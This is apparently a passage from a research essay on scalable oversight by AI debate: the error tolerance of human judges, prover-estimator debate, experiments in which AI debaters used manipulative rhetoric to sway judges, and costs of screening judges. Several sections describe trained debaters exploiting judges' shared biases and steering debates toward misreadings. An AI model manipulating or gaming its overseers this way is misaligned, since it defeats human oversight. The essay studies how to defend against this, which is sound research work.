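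Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Earlier in 2026, the company pointed out in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that superforecasters still led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. After the July report, it argued in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing new AI systems with forecasts that superforecasters had made in July 2024, working largely alone and with little updating.

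Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer, but the tournament data support its point. Teamwork and frequent updating were two of superforecasters' biggest advantages, and the benchmark mostly removed both. Taking the median of their forecasts made up for some of that loss, though, by reducing noise. The institute acknowledges that its comparison with the 2024 forecasts grows less reliable over time, and it planned to collect new forecasts in fall 2026.

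Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, raised a different problem, which affects the scores of both people and AI systems. On market questions, ForecastBench shows forecasters the current market price, so anyone can get a good score by repeating it. Of the 527 forecasters tested by August 2026, 442 scored worse than the price they had seen. After correcting for the number of comparisons, Dominus found that none had demonstrably beaten it, including Cassi's system and the superforecaster median. A tie on these questions may therefore show only that people and AI systems both stayed close to the market price.

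## What probabilistic debate requires of its human judges

Superforecasters predict world events better than almost anyone, but a lab can't tell from this whether they would judge debates well enough. It first needs to know how much human error debate can tolerate. The theory of debate gives a partial answer, which is that the tolerable error depends mostly on the structure of the argument. If a conclusion rests on many pieces of evidence and can survive losing some, judges can be off by several percentage points, but if it needs every step in a long chain to be right, an error of one point may be too much. In experiments, ordinary judges make far larger errors than that.

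### How a small error grows

Brown-Cohen and colleagues model human judgment as a random oracle in doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 design with the caffeine example. The oracle is a black box that answers yes or no with a fixed probability for each question. If three quarters of raters would say that a study has a clear flaw, the oracle answers yes to that question 75% of the time.

Reviewing the caffeine research might involve hundreds of such questions. The theory assumes that the full review, if anyone could afford to have people check every step, would reach the right answer more than two thirds of the time. It also assumes a limit on how much small changes in the oracle can affect the result:

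change in the probability of the final answer < K × largest change in any of the oracle's probabilities

K measures how sensitive the procedure is. At worst, it grows in proportion to the number of steps.

In the theorem, the human oracle defines the right answer, so the condition serves to limit the effect of errors in the debaters' probabilities. But it holds for any two oracles, so it can also be used to compare real raters with ideal ones, who know everything relevant and have unlimited time to think. Suppose the real raters' probabilities are never more than 0.01 away from the ideal raters'. If K = 10, the probability of the final answer changes by less than 0.10. A right answer that would have had a probability of 0.67 still has at least 0.57, so repeating the procedure and taking the majority result will usually find it. If K = 100, the limit on the change is 1, so the condition guarantees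 nothing.

For example, suppose a conclusion holds only if every step of an argument is right, and ideal raters would approve every step. If real raters approve each step 99% of the time, a ten-step argument passes 90% of the time (0.99^10), but a hundred-step argument passes only 37%.

To keep the right answer above 50%, the largest error cannot exceed 1/(6K), because two thirds is one sixth more than a half. That limit is 1.7 percentage points for K = 10 and 0.17 for K = 100.

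This standard is demanding because it applies to the largest error, not the average one. Judge A, who gave every claim a 60% chance of being true, was perfectly calibrated but would be 40 points off on a claim that ideal raters would all accept. Debate therefore needs judges with good resolution as well as good calibration. Calibration is still useful because a well-calibrated judge who says 60% is warning the lab that the claim is too hard for the judge, and the lab can then throw out that debate or ask someone else.

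Checking a probability this precisely also takes many people. If about 75% of raters agree that a study is flawed, estimating that share to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 7,200 ratings, but estimating it to within ten points takes only 72. In the theorem, the number of ratings grows with the square of K. The constants in the published protocol imply about 20 million ratings even for K = 1, though researchers rarely try to keep such numbers small in proofs like this.

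### Prover-estimator debate

In the newer design, an AI system assigns the probabilities. This design addresses the obfuscated arguments problem, a weakness in earlier kinds of debate in which a dishonest debater can break a false claim into pieces so that one piece is false but nobody can find it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues revised the design in July 2026 to correct an error in the main theorem.

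For example, a quick test can show that a huge number isn't prime without finding any of its factors. A debater who falsely says the number is prime can split the smaller numbers into ten ranges and claim, for each range, that it contains no factor. The opponent knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which one to attack.

In prover-estimator debate, the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. The debate works like this:

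1. One AI system, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Another, the estimator, gives the probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward, which is larger on average if the estimator's probability favors its answer.
2. The prover states whether the estimator's probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. If they imply a different probability for the main claim than the one it gave before, the prover wins an amount proportional to the gap for having named the right direction, or loses that amount for having named the wrong one.
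4. The prover picks a subclaim, and the two systems repeat steps 2 and 3 for higher stakes.
5. In the last round, a human rules on the claim that remains, and the prover wins or loses according to the gap between this ruling and the estimator's probability.

The estimator loses whatever the prover wins. Suppose exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor. The estimator can give each range a 90% chance of containing none. If the prover picks a range at random and says that 90% is too low, and the truth about that range eventually becomes known, the prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time. Its average gain is zero, so obfuscation gives it no advantage.

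The human judge only has to rule correctly on one small claim. The theory assumes they do, because it defines the correct answer to that claim as whatever the human oracle says.

### How much bias the newer design can absorb

An honest prover can rely on winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims don't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number, ρ (rho), which is lower for more stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ × ε whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being wrong.

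The paper's example is the claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. With 60 studies, that means 40 for the drug and 20 against. Suppose ten of the 40, chosen at random, are wrong. The count becomes 30 to 30, so the conclusion is certain to change, while each supporting study has a 25% chance of being wrong. The conclusion's probability of changing is therefore four times each study's probability of being wrong (1 = 4 × 0.25), so ρ is 4.

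A bigger majority makes the argument more stable. If 54 of the 60 studies supported the drug, 24 of them would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, and ρ would be only 2.25. A chain of ten steps that must all be right has a ρ of 10, because one wrong step always breaks the chain, even if each step has only a 10% chance of being the wrong one.

If the argument is stable and the prover can answer every subclaim correctly, the theorem guarantees an honest prover an average reward of at least:

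1 / ρ^(d+1)

Here d is the number of times the debate breaks a claim into subclaims. A prover that always gives the wrong answer has an expected reward of roughly zero against a good estimator, so this margin is the prover's incentive to be honest during training. For ρ = 4 and d = 2, the margin is 1/64, or about 0.016.

The human's ruling counts at full weight in the last round. Suppose the estimator is honest but the judge wrongly rejects 1.6% of the true claims that an honest prover brings to the last round. The prover then loses an average of 0.016, which cancels its whole margin. This is a worst-case illustration and not a theorem, since Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove nothing about judges who make mistakes. The same calculation for other arguments gives:

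| Stability (ρ) | Margin with d = 1 | Margin with d = 2 | Margin with d = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.016 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |

So a judge who is wrong 5% of the time might be good enough for shallow debates about well-supported conclusions but far too unreliable for deep debates about fragile ones. A lab could therefore accept less accurate judges if it chose questions of the first kind. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols might do this for mathematics, where arguments often depend on every step, by having a computer check the proofs and leaving only the less exact claims to debate.

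### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Adding judges to a panel helps much less if they make the same mistakes. Suppose each judge is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. A majority vote of five such judges is wrong only 0.9% of the time, which is within the 1.6% margin. But if all the judges are wrong about the same 10% of claims, the majority is also wrong 10% of the time, however large the panel.

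There are many reasons to expect judges to make the same mistakes. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the possible sources of systematic error in human judgments.

Training can make these errors worse. Both debate designs reward AI systems for predicting human raters' answers, including the mistaken ones. If nearly everyone misreads a certain kind of statistic, debaters will learn to treat the misreading as fact, and they may also learn to steer debates toward it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues similarly that when AI systems do safety research, training removes the mistakes that human reviewers catch, so the mistakes that remain are mostly ones reviewers miss.

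In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Geoffrey Irving proposed a way to make debate more robust to systematic human errors. The lab assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction of questions, but it doesn't know which ones. The debater attacking a claim may overturn human answers, as long as its rule for choosing them would affect no more than that fraction of questions. If the other side can still win, its argument doesn't depend on the few answers that people might have got wrong.

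Irving points out that it is difficult to decide which questions to count. People might be wrong about only one in a thousand of the questions they normally meet, but if trained debaters learned to end half of their debates on questions that people get wrong, the judges would be wrong half the time. A reader of the post argued that the questions that matter to any single debate are a tiny fraction of all possible questions, so the attacker might overturn every one of them and stay within the limit.

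Another reader asked how anyone could measure the error rate without an answer key. One person suggested in reply giving some of the questions to teams of experts with more time, and seeing how often they disagree with the ordinary judges. This would find mistakes caused by haste or ignorance, but not those the experts share.

A calibration test on ordinary questions has the same weakness, because it can't measure how often people are wrong about the claims that trained debaters choose to show them.

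### The threshold conjecture

Neither theory predicts what happens as judges get gradually worse. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell guess that debate works above some threshold of ability and fails below it.

Majority voting has the same kind of threshold, at 50% accuracy per judge. If 11 independent judges are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 75% of the time, but if they are each right 40% of the time, the majority is right only 25% of the time.

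Irving and Askell call the threshold "only intuition" and give two ways it could be wrong. There could be a wide middle range where debate helps somewhat, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. In the second case, no single test could certify someone as a good judge.

The evidence so far comes mostly from AI judges, and it is mixed. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports an experiment in which a weakened AI judge gained more than a stronger one from an extra round of rebuttal. Training with the weak judge and that extra round led to almost the same accuracy as training with the stronger judge and no rebuttal. This is the opposite of what we would expect if judges simply needed a minimum level of ability to benefit from debate. But Carro and colleagues' results look more consistent with such a minimum,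 since debate raised the accuracy of one strong AI judge, GPT-5.2, from 85% to 90% and lowered that of a much smaller model, Gemma-3-4B, from 72% to 48%. They also cite Kenton and others (2024), who found that debate could reduce accuracy both when the judge was much weaker than the debaters and when it was the same model. So debate may help most when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters.

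Irving and Askell also asked whether researchers can tell good judges from bad ones. They suggested comparing a person's verdicts with those of other judges, people with more time to think, or known experts. Ideally the method wouldn't need an answer key, because labs want to use debate on questions without known answers. But researchers would need one at first to test the method.

They also wanted to know whether someone who judges well in one subject judges well in others. They distinguished this skill from knowledge, which often doesn't carry over. A chemist may know nothing about contract law but still notice when a lawyer dodges a question. If judging skill doesn't transfer, success on test questions would be weak evidence of how well someone would judge the unfamiliar arguments that advanced AI systems might make.

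Their own informal trials show that a judge's ability isn't the only thing that matters. In one trial, two people debated a question in theoretical computer science before a lay judge. The judge sided with the liar because of a simple misunderstanding of the question, which the honest debater didn't know about and so never corrected. Letting a judge ask questions in a second debate fixed the problem. Some judges who seem bad may therefore just need a chance to say what confuses them.

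### What experiments with human judges have found

Carro and colleagues recount the earlier experiments. In 2022, Parrish and others found that short debates didn't help people answer difficult questions about a text. Michael and others (2023) gave the debaters a text that the judges couldn't see, and the judges did better after a debate than after hearing from a single adviser. Khan and others (2024) used a similar setup with AI debaters and found that human judges benefited substantially. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers selected for more persuasive debaters. This is encouraging, because if people fell below a threshold for judging debates, more persuasive debaters would have made them less accurate.

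Later results are less consistent. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes an experiment in which people answered difficult factual questions with help from a language model. Some also saw one argument from the model for each of the two possible answers. Participants mostly deferred to the model, and their overall accuracy was lower than the model's. Showing them both arguments didn't change this, and neither did telling them about financial incentives. A single exchange of arguments is a weak form of debate, but the result shows that people may not use opposing arguments even when they have them.

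In their study of claims about COVID-19, Rahman and colleagues measured judges' Brier scores before and after the arguments. The scores improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after debate, but worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after a single adviser argued one side. Judges who began with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 were about 15 percentage points more accurate with debate than with the adviser. For skeptics, the advantage was less than a third of that.

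In Carro and colleagues' experiments, judges' confidence was informative but too high. Among people who judged after reading a debate, 61% were right. Of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right. If their ratings were meant as probabilities, these judges were overconfident by at least 10 points. A lab that kept only these high-confidence verdicts would still be wrong a quarter of the time and would discard 72% of the judgments.

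Combining judges' votes helped a little. Small groups were right 65% of the time when the researchers gave more weight to the votes of confident members. Discussing the debate with each other before giving a final answer made no difference to people's accuracy (63% before discussion and 62% after).

None of these debaters had trained against human judges, so the results may be optimistic. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested what happens when one side uses manipulative rhetoric. They had AI systems debate which of two suspects was guilty in a detective story, and 369 people each judged one debate. In most of the debates, one side used a style the researchers had designed to exploit a known bias. That side was telling the truth in some of these debates but not others.

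The rhetoric shifted verdicts toward the side that used it by 8.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2), although the evidence in the stories was the same either way. A bias of that size would cancel all but the two largest margins in the table above, those for the most stable arguments with d = 1 or 2. The researchers had kept only manipulations that swayed at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction, so randomly chosen rhetoric would probably shift verdicts less. But a debater in training would also keep whatever worked, and it could practice on far more than six judges.

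Liu and colleagues also found signs that some judges resisted the rhetoric. The 88 people who correctly identified which side was using the rhetoric chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. People who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. A lab could try training judges to identify rhetoric and to look for physical evidence, though these comparisons don't show that doing either caused the better verdicts.

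Judges were also right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. That would be a very large bias, but it may not be real. The researchers used only four stories and kept the same speaking order throughout each one, so the two stories in which the truthful side spoke first may have been easier.

All these error rates are far above the 1.6% in the worked example. The comparison is a bit unfair, because these judges ruled on a whole dispute, while both theoretical designs would give a judge one narrow claim at the end of a long argument. People may be much better at judging narrow claims. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' software example, the judge only has to check which version of a code library a company is running.

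The experiments also can't show how much judges differ in skill. In the studies by Carro et al. and Liu et al., each person judged only one debate, so a correct verdict could reflect skill, luck or an easy question. Suppose judges' true accuracy averages 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 points between people. Luck would still account for half of the variance in their scores after 24 debates each, and about a fifth after 100.

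Certifying an individual judge would take even longer. The judge would have to rule correctly on about 190 claims in a row before a lab could be 95% confident that the judge's error rate was below 1.6%, and the result would apply only to claims like those in the test.

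## Would screening on these traits supply reliable judges?

Screening would probably give a lab somewhat better judges, but there is little reason yet to think it would give reliable ones. The tests predict forecasting accuracy, and there is hardly any evidence on whether they also predict who can tell an honest debater from a skilled liar. Practice debates with known answers would measure that ability directly but would cost much more. Even a weak test may be worth using because it costs little.

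### The arithmetic of selection

Suppose a lab tests a large group of candidates and hires the top 10%. If scores follow a bell curve, the people hired average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean on the test. Their lead in judging skill is smaller, because the test measures that skill imperfectly:

average lead in skill = correlation between test and skill × 1.755

Single traits in the tournaments typically had a correlation of 0.2, which gives a lead of 0.35 standard deviations. The Forecasting Research Institute's full battery achieved a correlation of 0.67, which gives a lead of 1.18 standard deviations.

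A lab would still hire some judges who are worse than the average candidate. At a correlation of 0.2, people who score 1.755 on the test have an expected skill of 0.35, but their actual skill varies around that with a standard deviation of 0.98 (√(1 − 0.2²)). About 36% of them are worse than the average candidate, whose skill is only 0.36 of those standard deviations below their expected skill (0.35/0.98). At a correlation of 0.67, their expected skill is higher and the standard deviation is only 0.74, so the share drops to about 6%. Among everyone in the top 10%, including those who barely made it, the shares are about 36% and 7%.

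The last column below assumes that candidates judge 60% of debates correctly on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points between people.

| Correlation between test and judging skill | Average lead of those hired, in standard deviations | Share of those hired who are worse than the average candidate | Average accuracy of those hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 36% | 63.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 16% | 68.8% |
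| 0.67 | 1.18 | 7% | 71.8% |

A stricter cutoff doesn't make up for a weak test. At a correlation of 0.2, hiring only the top 1% rather than the top 10% raises the lead from 0.35 to 0.53 standard deviations, but the lab has to test 100 candidates for each judge instead of 10.

The correlations of 0.2 and 0.67 are with forecasting accuracy, so the gain in judging could be much smaller. Suppose forecasting skill and judging skill correlate at 0.5, and the tests predict judging skill only through its overlap with forecasting skill. The battery would then correlate with judging skill at about 0.34 (0.67 × 0.5), and the lead would be 0.59 instead of 1.18. For a trait that correlates with forecasting accuracy at 0.2, the lead would be only 0.18.

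The gain in calibration is unknown, because forecasting accuracy mixes calibration with resolution. In the Uppsala study, numeracy correlated at −0.33 with calibration error, which would make the most numerate 10% about 0.58 standard deviations better calibrated than average. But participants in that study judged statements about countries, with nobody arguing for or against them.

### What has to be true for screening to work

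The case for screening rests on five premises:

1. Judging skill is fairly stable from one subject to the next.
2. A test or track record can measure it.
3. People who forecast well also judge well when skilled debaters choose the evidence.
4. The selected judges make few errors, and they don't all make the same ones.
5. A lab can find and pay enough of these people without making the pool too narrow for questions about values.

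### Stability across subjects

Debaters may argue about medicine one day and contract law the next, so a judge who does well only on familiar subjects is of limited use. Discouragingly, Dentakos found that students' resolution on one quiz barely predicted their resolution on another.

Tetlock's experts were more consistent. In figures Atanasov and Himmelstein collected from his work, resolution inside an expert's specialty correlated at 0.31 with resolution outside it, and resolution on short-term questions correlated at 0.44 with resolution on long-term ones. Experts in the top 10% for resolution in their own field would therefore average about 0.54 standard deviations above the mean in other fields (0.31 × 1.755). That is less than a third of their lead in their own field, though some of the drop occurs because luck had raised their scores there.

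A lab could also keep checking judges after hiring them by mixing debates with known answers into their work. This would catch a judge who had become careless or didn't know enough about a new subject to judge it well. It would work only if judges couldn't tell the checks from the real debates.

### Measuring the skill

Existing tests predict accurate forecasts much better than they identify calibrated people. In the pilot study by Merkle and colleagues, calibration on the general-knowledge quiz correlated most strongly (0.44) with the share of quiz questions that people got right. This may be the familiar problem that people who know more answers can look better calibrated without being better at judging what they know. Calibration's next strongest correlation (0.33) was with Ho and colleagues' coherence questionnaire.

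Coherence may therefore deserve a place in a screening test. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that an 18-item version of the questionnaire correlated with forecasting error at −0.50 and a 9-item version at −0.39. Those are large correlations for a short test, but they too are with overall accuracy rather than calibration alone.

Cheating is a more practical worry. A candidate who takes a reasoning test at home can ask an AI model for the answers, and a high score would then not measure the candidate's own reasoning. Supervised testing would prevent this but cost more.

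A forecasting record is harder to fake, but it takes months to build and partly reflects effort that wouldn't help someone judge a debate in one sitting.

### From forecasting to debate

The weakest part of the argument for screening is the step from forecasting to judging debates. Forecasters look for their own evidence about events that aren't designed to fool them. Debate judges mostly see what the debaters choose to show them, and one debater may be well practiced at making false claims look true.

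Some evidence suggests that forecasting skill carries over to a different format. In *Crowd Prediction Systems*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024) studied Good Judgment Project forecasters who had reached the top 2% by betting in prediction markets. The researchers expected them to do worse than other elite forecasters when they had to state probabilities, since trading takes skills of its own, but they did just as well. However, both groups answered the same kinds of question and could look up whatever they liked, so this is a much smaller change than moving from forecasting to judging debates.

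Experiments on persuasion come closer to what judges would face. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer 30 tricky questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an adviser before answering again. Some people had a helpful AI assistant, which argued for the right answer in the early conversations, and others had an unhelpful one, which argued for the wrong answer. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people followed the helpful assistant 67% of the time and the unhelpful one 21%. Without that feedback, the unhelpful assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the helpful one 38%.

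People with a high need for cognition, meaning they enjoy hard thinking, were best at resisting persuasion, so the trait might be useful for screening judges. But people who resist persuasion don't necessarily judge well, because a judge who never changes their mind will reject sound arguments along with bad ones. Need for cognition is also self-reported on a questionnaire, and applicants for a paid job have an incentive to say they enjoy thinking.

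Evidence on the other traits is thin. More numerate students were only slightly less overconfident about science reports. Open-minded students rated arguments more fairly, but mainly when researchers told them to set their own opinions aside. In Haran and colleagues' football study, open-minded people did slightly worse when the facts suggested the wrong answer.

Liu and colleagues tested human judges against manipulative AI debaters, but asked the judges about their experience instead of measuring their reasoning. No kind of self-reported expertise helped. Judges who said they were very familiar with detective stories were right 42% of the time, compared with 58% for those who were less familiar. Judges who knew about the trick a debater was using were just as likely to fall for it. Judges who correctly identified the manipulative side were less likely to choose it, but were no more accurate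 overall (52% against 51%), perhaps because they marked that side down even when it was telling the truth.

Confidence was no better as a guide. Judges who rated their confidence at 6 or 7 out of 7 were right less than half the time. Highly confident verdicts were more reliable than others in the experiments by Carro and colleagues, where nobody had designed the arguments to exploit biases. The questions also differed between the studies, but confidence may stop indicating accuracy once debaters learn to manipulate it.

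Debate gives the judge help that people in Jones and colleagues' experiments didn't have, because an opponent can point out the trick. The judge then only has to recognize a good objection, which may take less skill than finding the flaw alone. Reasoning tests may predict that skill well, but nobody seems to have checked either possibility.

### Errors that selected judges share

Screening could make judges' mistakes more alike, which would make panels less useful. Suppose a lab takes the majority verdict of five judges. If unscreened judges are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their panels are right 68% of the time. Judges chosen with a test that correlates with skill at 0.2 would each be right 63.5% of the time, and their panels would be right 74% of the time if they also erred independently. But if the screened judges think so similarly that they all give the same verdict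 on half the claims, their panels would be right only about 69% of the time, barely more often than unscreened panels.

To account for this, Atanasov and Himmelstein describe a "contribution score", which measures how much a group's accuracy would change if it lost a particular member. Suppose 20 forecasters are equally skilled, but 19 of them always say the same thing. The twentieth may add more to the group than any of the others, because that person may know something the rest don't. A lab could choose judges by contribution score instead of taking those with the highest individual scores.

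Choosing judges who hold mainstream views is another option, but the whole pool would start out wrong on any question where the mainstream view is mistaken. It would have worked well for the claims in the COVID-19 study, where Rahman and colleagues found that debate helped judges with mainstream views the most. Those judges went from a right answer to a wrong one only 8.6% of the time after a debate, compared with 22.9% after hearing from a single adviser.

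Diversity may also matter when judges talk to each other. Carro and colleagues found that in panels of similar AI judges, a minority switched to the majority's answer more often when the minority was right than when it was wrong. In diverse panels, this pattern reversed.

None of this is a reason to prefer unscreened judges, who also share many errors. The main alternative to screening is to hire more people, but a larger panel doesn't remove shared errors, while better judges would at least make fewer of them. In forecasting, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues found that small elite crowds made more accurate predictions than ordinary crowds three times as large. But nobody was studying those elite forecasters to learn what fooled them, whereas debaters in training would effectively study their judges in this way.

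### Supply, pay and questions of value

Finding enough judges looks feasible if a short test suffices. A pool of 100 judges from the top 10% requires 1,000 candidates. Liu and colleagues recruited 400 people through the online platform Prolific for a 15-minute session and paid each $4.50, or $18 an hour, plus 50 cents for a correct verdict. The Good Judgment Project took thousands of forecasters, hundreds of questions and several years to find its elite, so repeating its approach would be far more expensive. Atanasov and Himmelstein warn that employment rules may limit a company's use of tests related to IQ.

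Questions about values are a harder problem for screening. Suppose the instructions for the caffeine review exclude any study that treated its participants unfairly. Perhaps 60% of the public would call one study unfair, but 80% of people with high scores on reasoning tests would. In doubly-efficient debate, the AI system has to predict the share of raters who agree, so the screened pool would train it to predict 80%. The lab would have changed whose opinions count without making the system more accurate.

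A lab could send factual subclaims to screened judges and questions about values to a representative sample of the public. That would work when facts and values are easy to separate, but *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* points out that values are entangled with a large number of facts about the world. For example, whether a study has a "clear" flaw depends partly on statistics and partly on how strict a reviewer ought to be. A lab could instead balance its screened pool by age, sex, politics and nationality. This would correct some of the distortion, but not any difference of opinion associated with the screened trait itself.

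### Comparing three screens

A lab could use trait tests, practice debates with known answers, or tests followed by practice debates for those who pass. The table below compares them under the following assumptions:

- Candidates' true accuracy averages 60%, with a standard deviation of 10 points.
- The lab hires one candidate in ten and pays $18 an hour.
- The trait tests are the 17-minute set from Merkle and colleagues' pilot, and they correlate with judging skill at 0.2.
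- Each candidate who reaches the practice stage judges 24 debates, which take 15 minutes each.

If judges' true accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, luck accounts for half the variance in their scores on 24 debates, so those scores correlate with true accuracy at about 0.71 (√0.5).

| Screen | Cost per judge hired | Average accuracy of those hired |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 60% |
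| Tests for all ten candidates | $51 | 63.5% |
| Practice debates for all ten | $1,080 | 72.4% |
| Tests for all ten, then practice debates for the best third | $411 | 70.2% |

Combining the tests with practice debates gets most of the benefit of giving every candidate practice debates, for less than half the cost. The same $411 spent on practice debates alone would cover only about four candidates per judge, and the people hired would be right about 68.8% of the time, only 1.4 points less than with the combined screen. The tests would still be worth including if their correlation with judging skill were above about 0.06. With a correlation of 0.5, the combined screen would do as well as giving every candidate practice debates.

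Screening can't do much if most people are about equally good at judging, so these figures depend heavily on how much judges really differ, which nobody has measured. If the standard deviation is 5 points instead of 10, giving practice debates to all ten candidates still costs $1,080 but produces judges who are right only 63.9% of the time.

Besides testing people, practice debates might also train them. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that people complied less and less with a deceptive AI system over successive questions, while their compliance with a truthful one held steady. Jones and colleagues' results suggest that this learning may depend on finding out the right answers.

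But people in both experiments could do well just by learning whom to distrust. One side is wrong in every debate, but which side varies, so judges have to learn to distrust bad arguments instead. They may learn this from feedback much more slowly.

Good practice debates are also hard to make. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists what they need, including a known answer, a plausible false answer, debaters who know more than the judge, and some facts that the judge can check. In the paper's prototype, two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each can reveal a single pixel at the end. A collection of photographs is enough to make many such debates, but they don't resemble the arguments a lab cares about. Debates between experts on real questions come closer but are much more expensive.

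None of the screens in the table selects judges with error rates close to as low as deep debates may require. A judge with 72% accuracy is wrong 28% of the time. People may be much more accurate on the narrow claims they would judge in real protocols, but then screening would also have less room to raise accuracy.

### An experiment to settle it

One experiment could test most of these premises. It would need about 600 people, recruited from wherever the lab actually plans to find its judges, so that the range of ability is realistic. They would go through four stages:

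1. Everyone takes the 17-minute set of tests, the coherence questionnaire, and questionnaires on open-mindedness and need for cognition.
2. Everyone judges 24 practice debates, giving a probability from 0% to 100% that a particular side is right. A random half learn the correct answer after each debate.
3. A few weeks later, everyone judges 24 new debates on different subjects, without feedback.
4. Everyone answers about 20 questions of value that have no agreed answer.

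At $18 an hour, the participants would cost about $140,000.

The choice of debates matters as much as the choice of people. Liu and colleagues used only four stories, and the share of correct verdicts ranged from 29% to 72% between stories, so a judge's score would have depended mostly on which story they got. The new experiment should use at least a hundred questions, give every judge a similar mix of difficulty, and randomize which side speaks first. The debaters should already have proved persuasive with a separate group of human judges. Otherwise honest debaters might win only because the liars were bad at lying. In half the debates, one side should use manipulative rhetoric, sometimes to support the truth and sometimes to oppose it.

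Because everyone completes every part of the study, the researchers can compare the three screens afterwards. For each screen, they would take the 60 people who would have been hired using it and check how they did in the later debates, which played no part in the selection. A trait that correlates with true judging skill at 0.2 should correlate with scores on the later debates at about 0.14. With 600 people, the margin of error is about 0.08, so the researchers would probably detect that correlation. Each group of 60 would also provide 1,440 probabilities, enough to measure its average overconfidence to within about 4 points, but resolution would need a separate analysis.

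The strongest evidence against screening would be a correlation near zero between people's scores on the practice debates and on the later ones. If judges differ as much as the table assumes, the correlation should be about 0.5. If it were near zero, either judges hardly differ in any lasting way or their skill doesn't carry over to new subjects, and no screen could do much good. If practice scores predicted later scores but the trait tests didn't, a lab should drop the tests and spend the money on practice debates.

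Screening could also fail in less obvious ways. The selected judges might be more accurate on ordinary debates but as easily swayed by rhetoric as everyone else. Their mistakes might overlap so much that a panel of five did no better than a larger unscreened panel that cost the same. Or their answers to questions of value might differ sharply from other people's, so a lab could use them only for factual claims.

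If screening passed all these tests, the researchers should train debaters against the selected judges, then repeat the later debates with new judges who passed the same screen. A drop in accuracy would show that the debaters had found weaknesses in judges that the screen does not detect.
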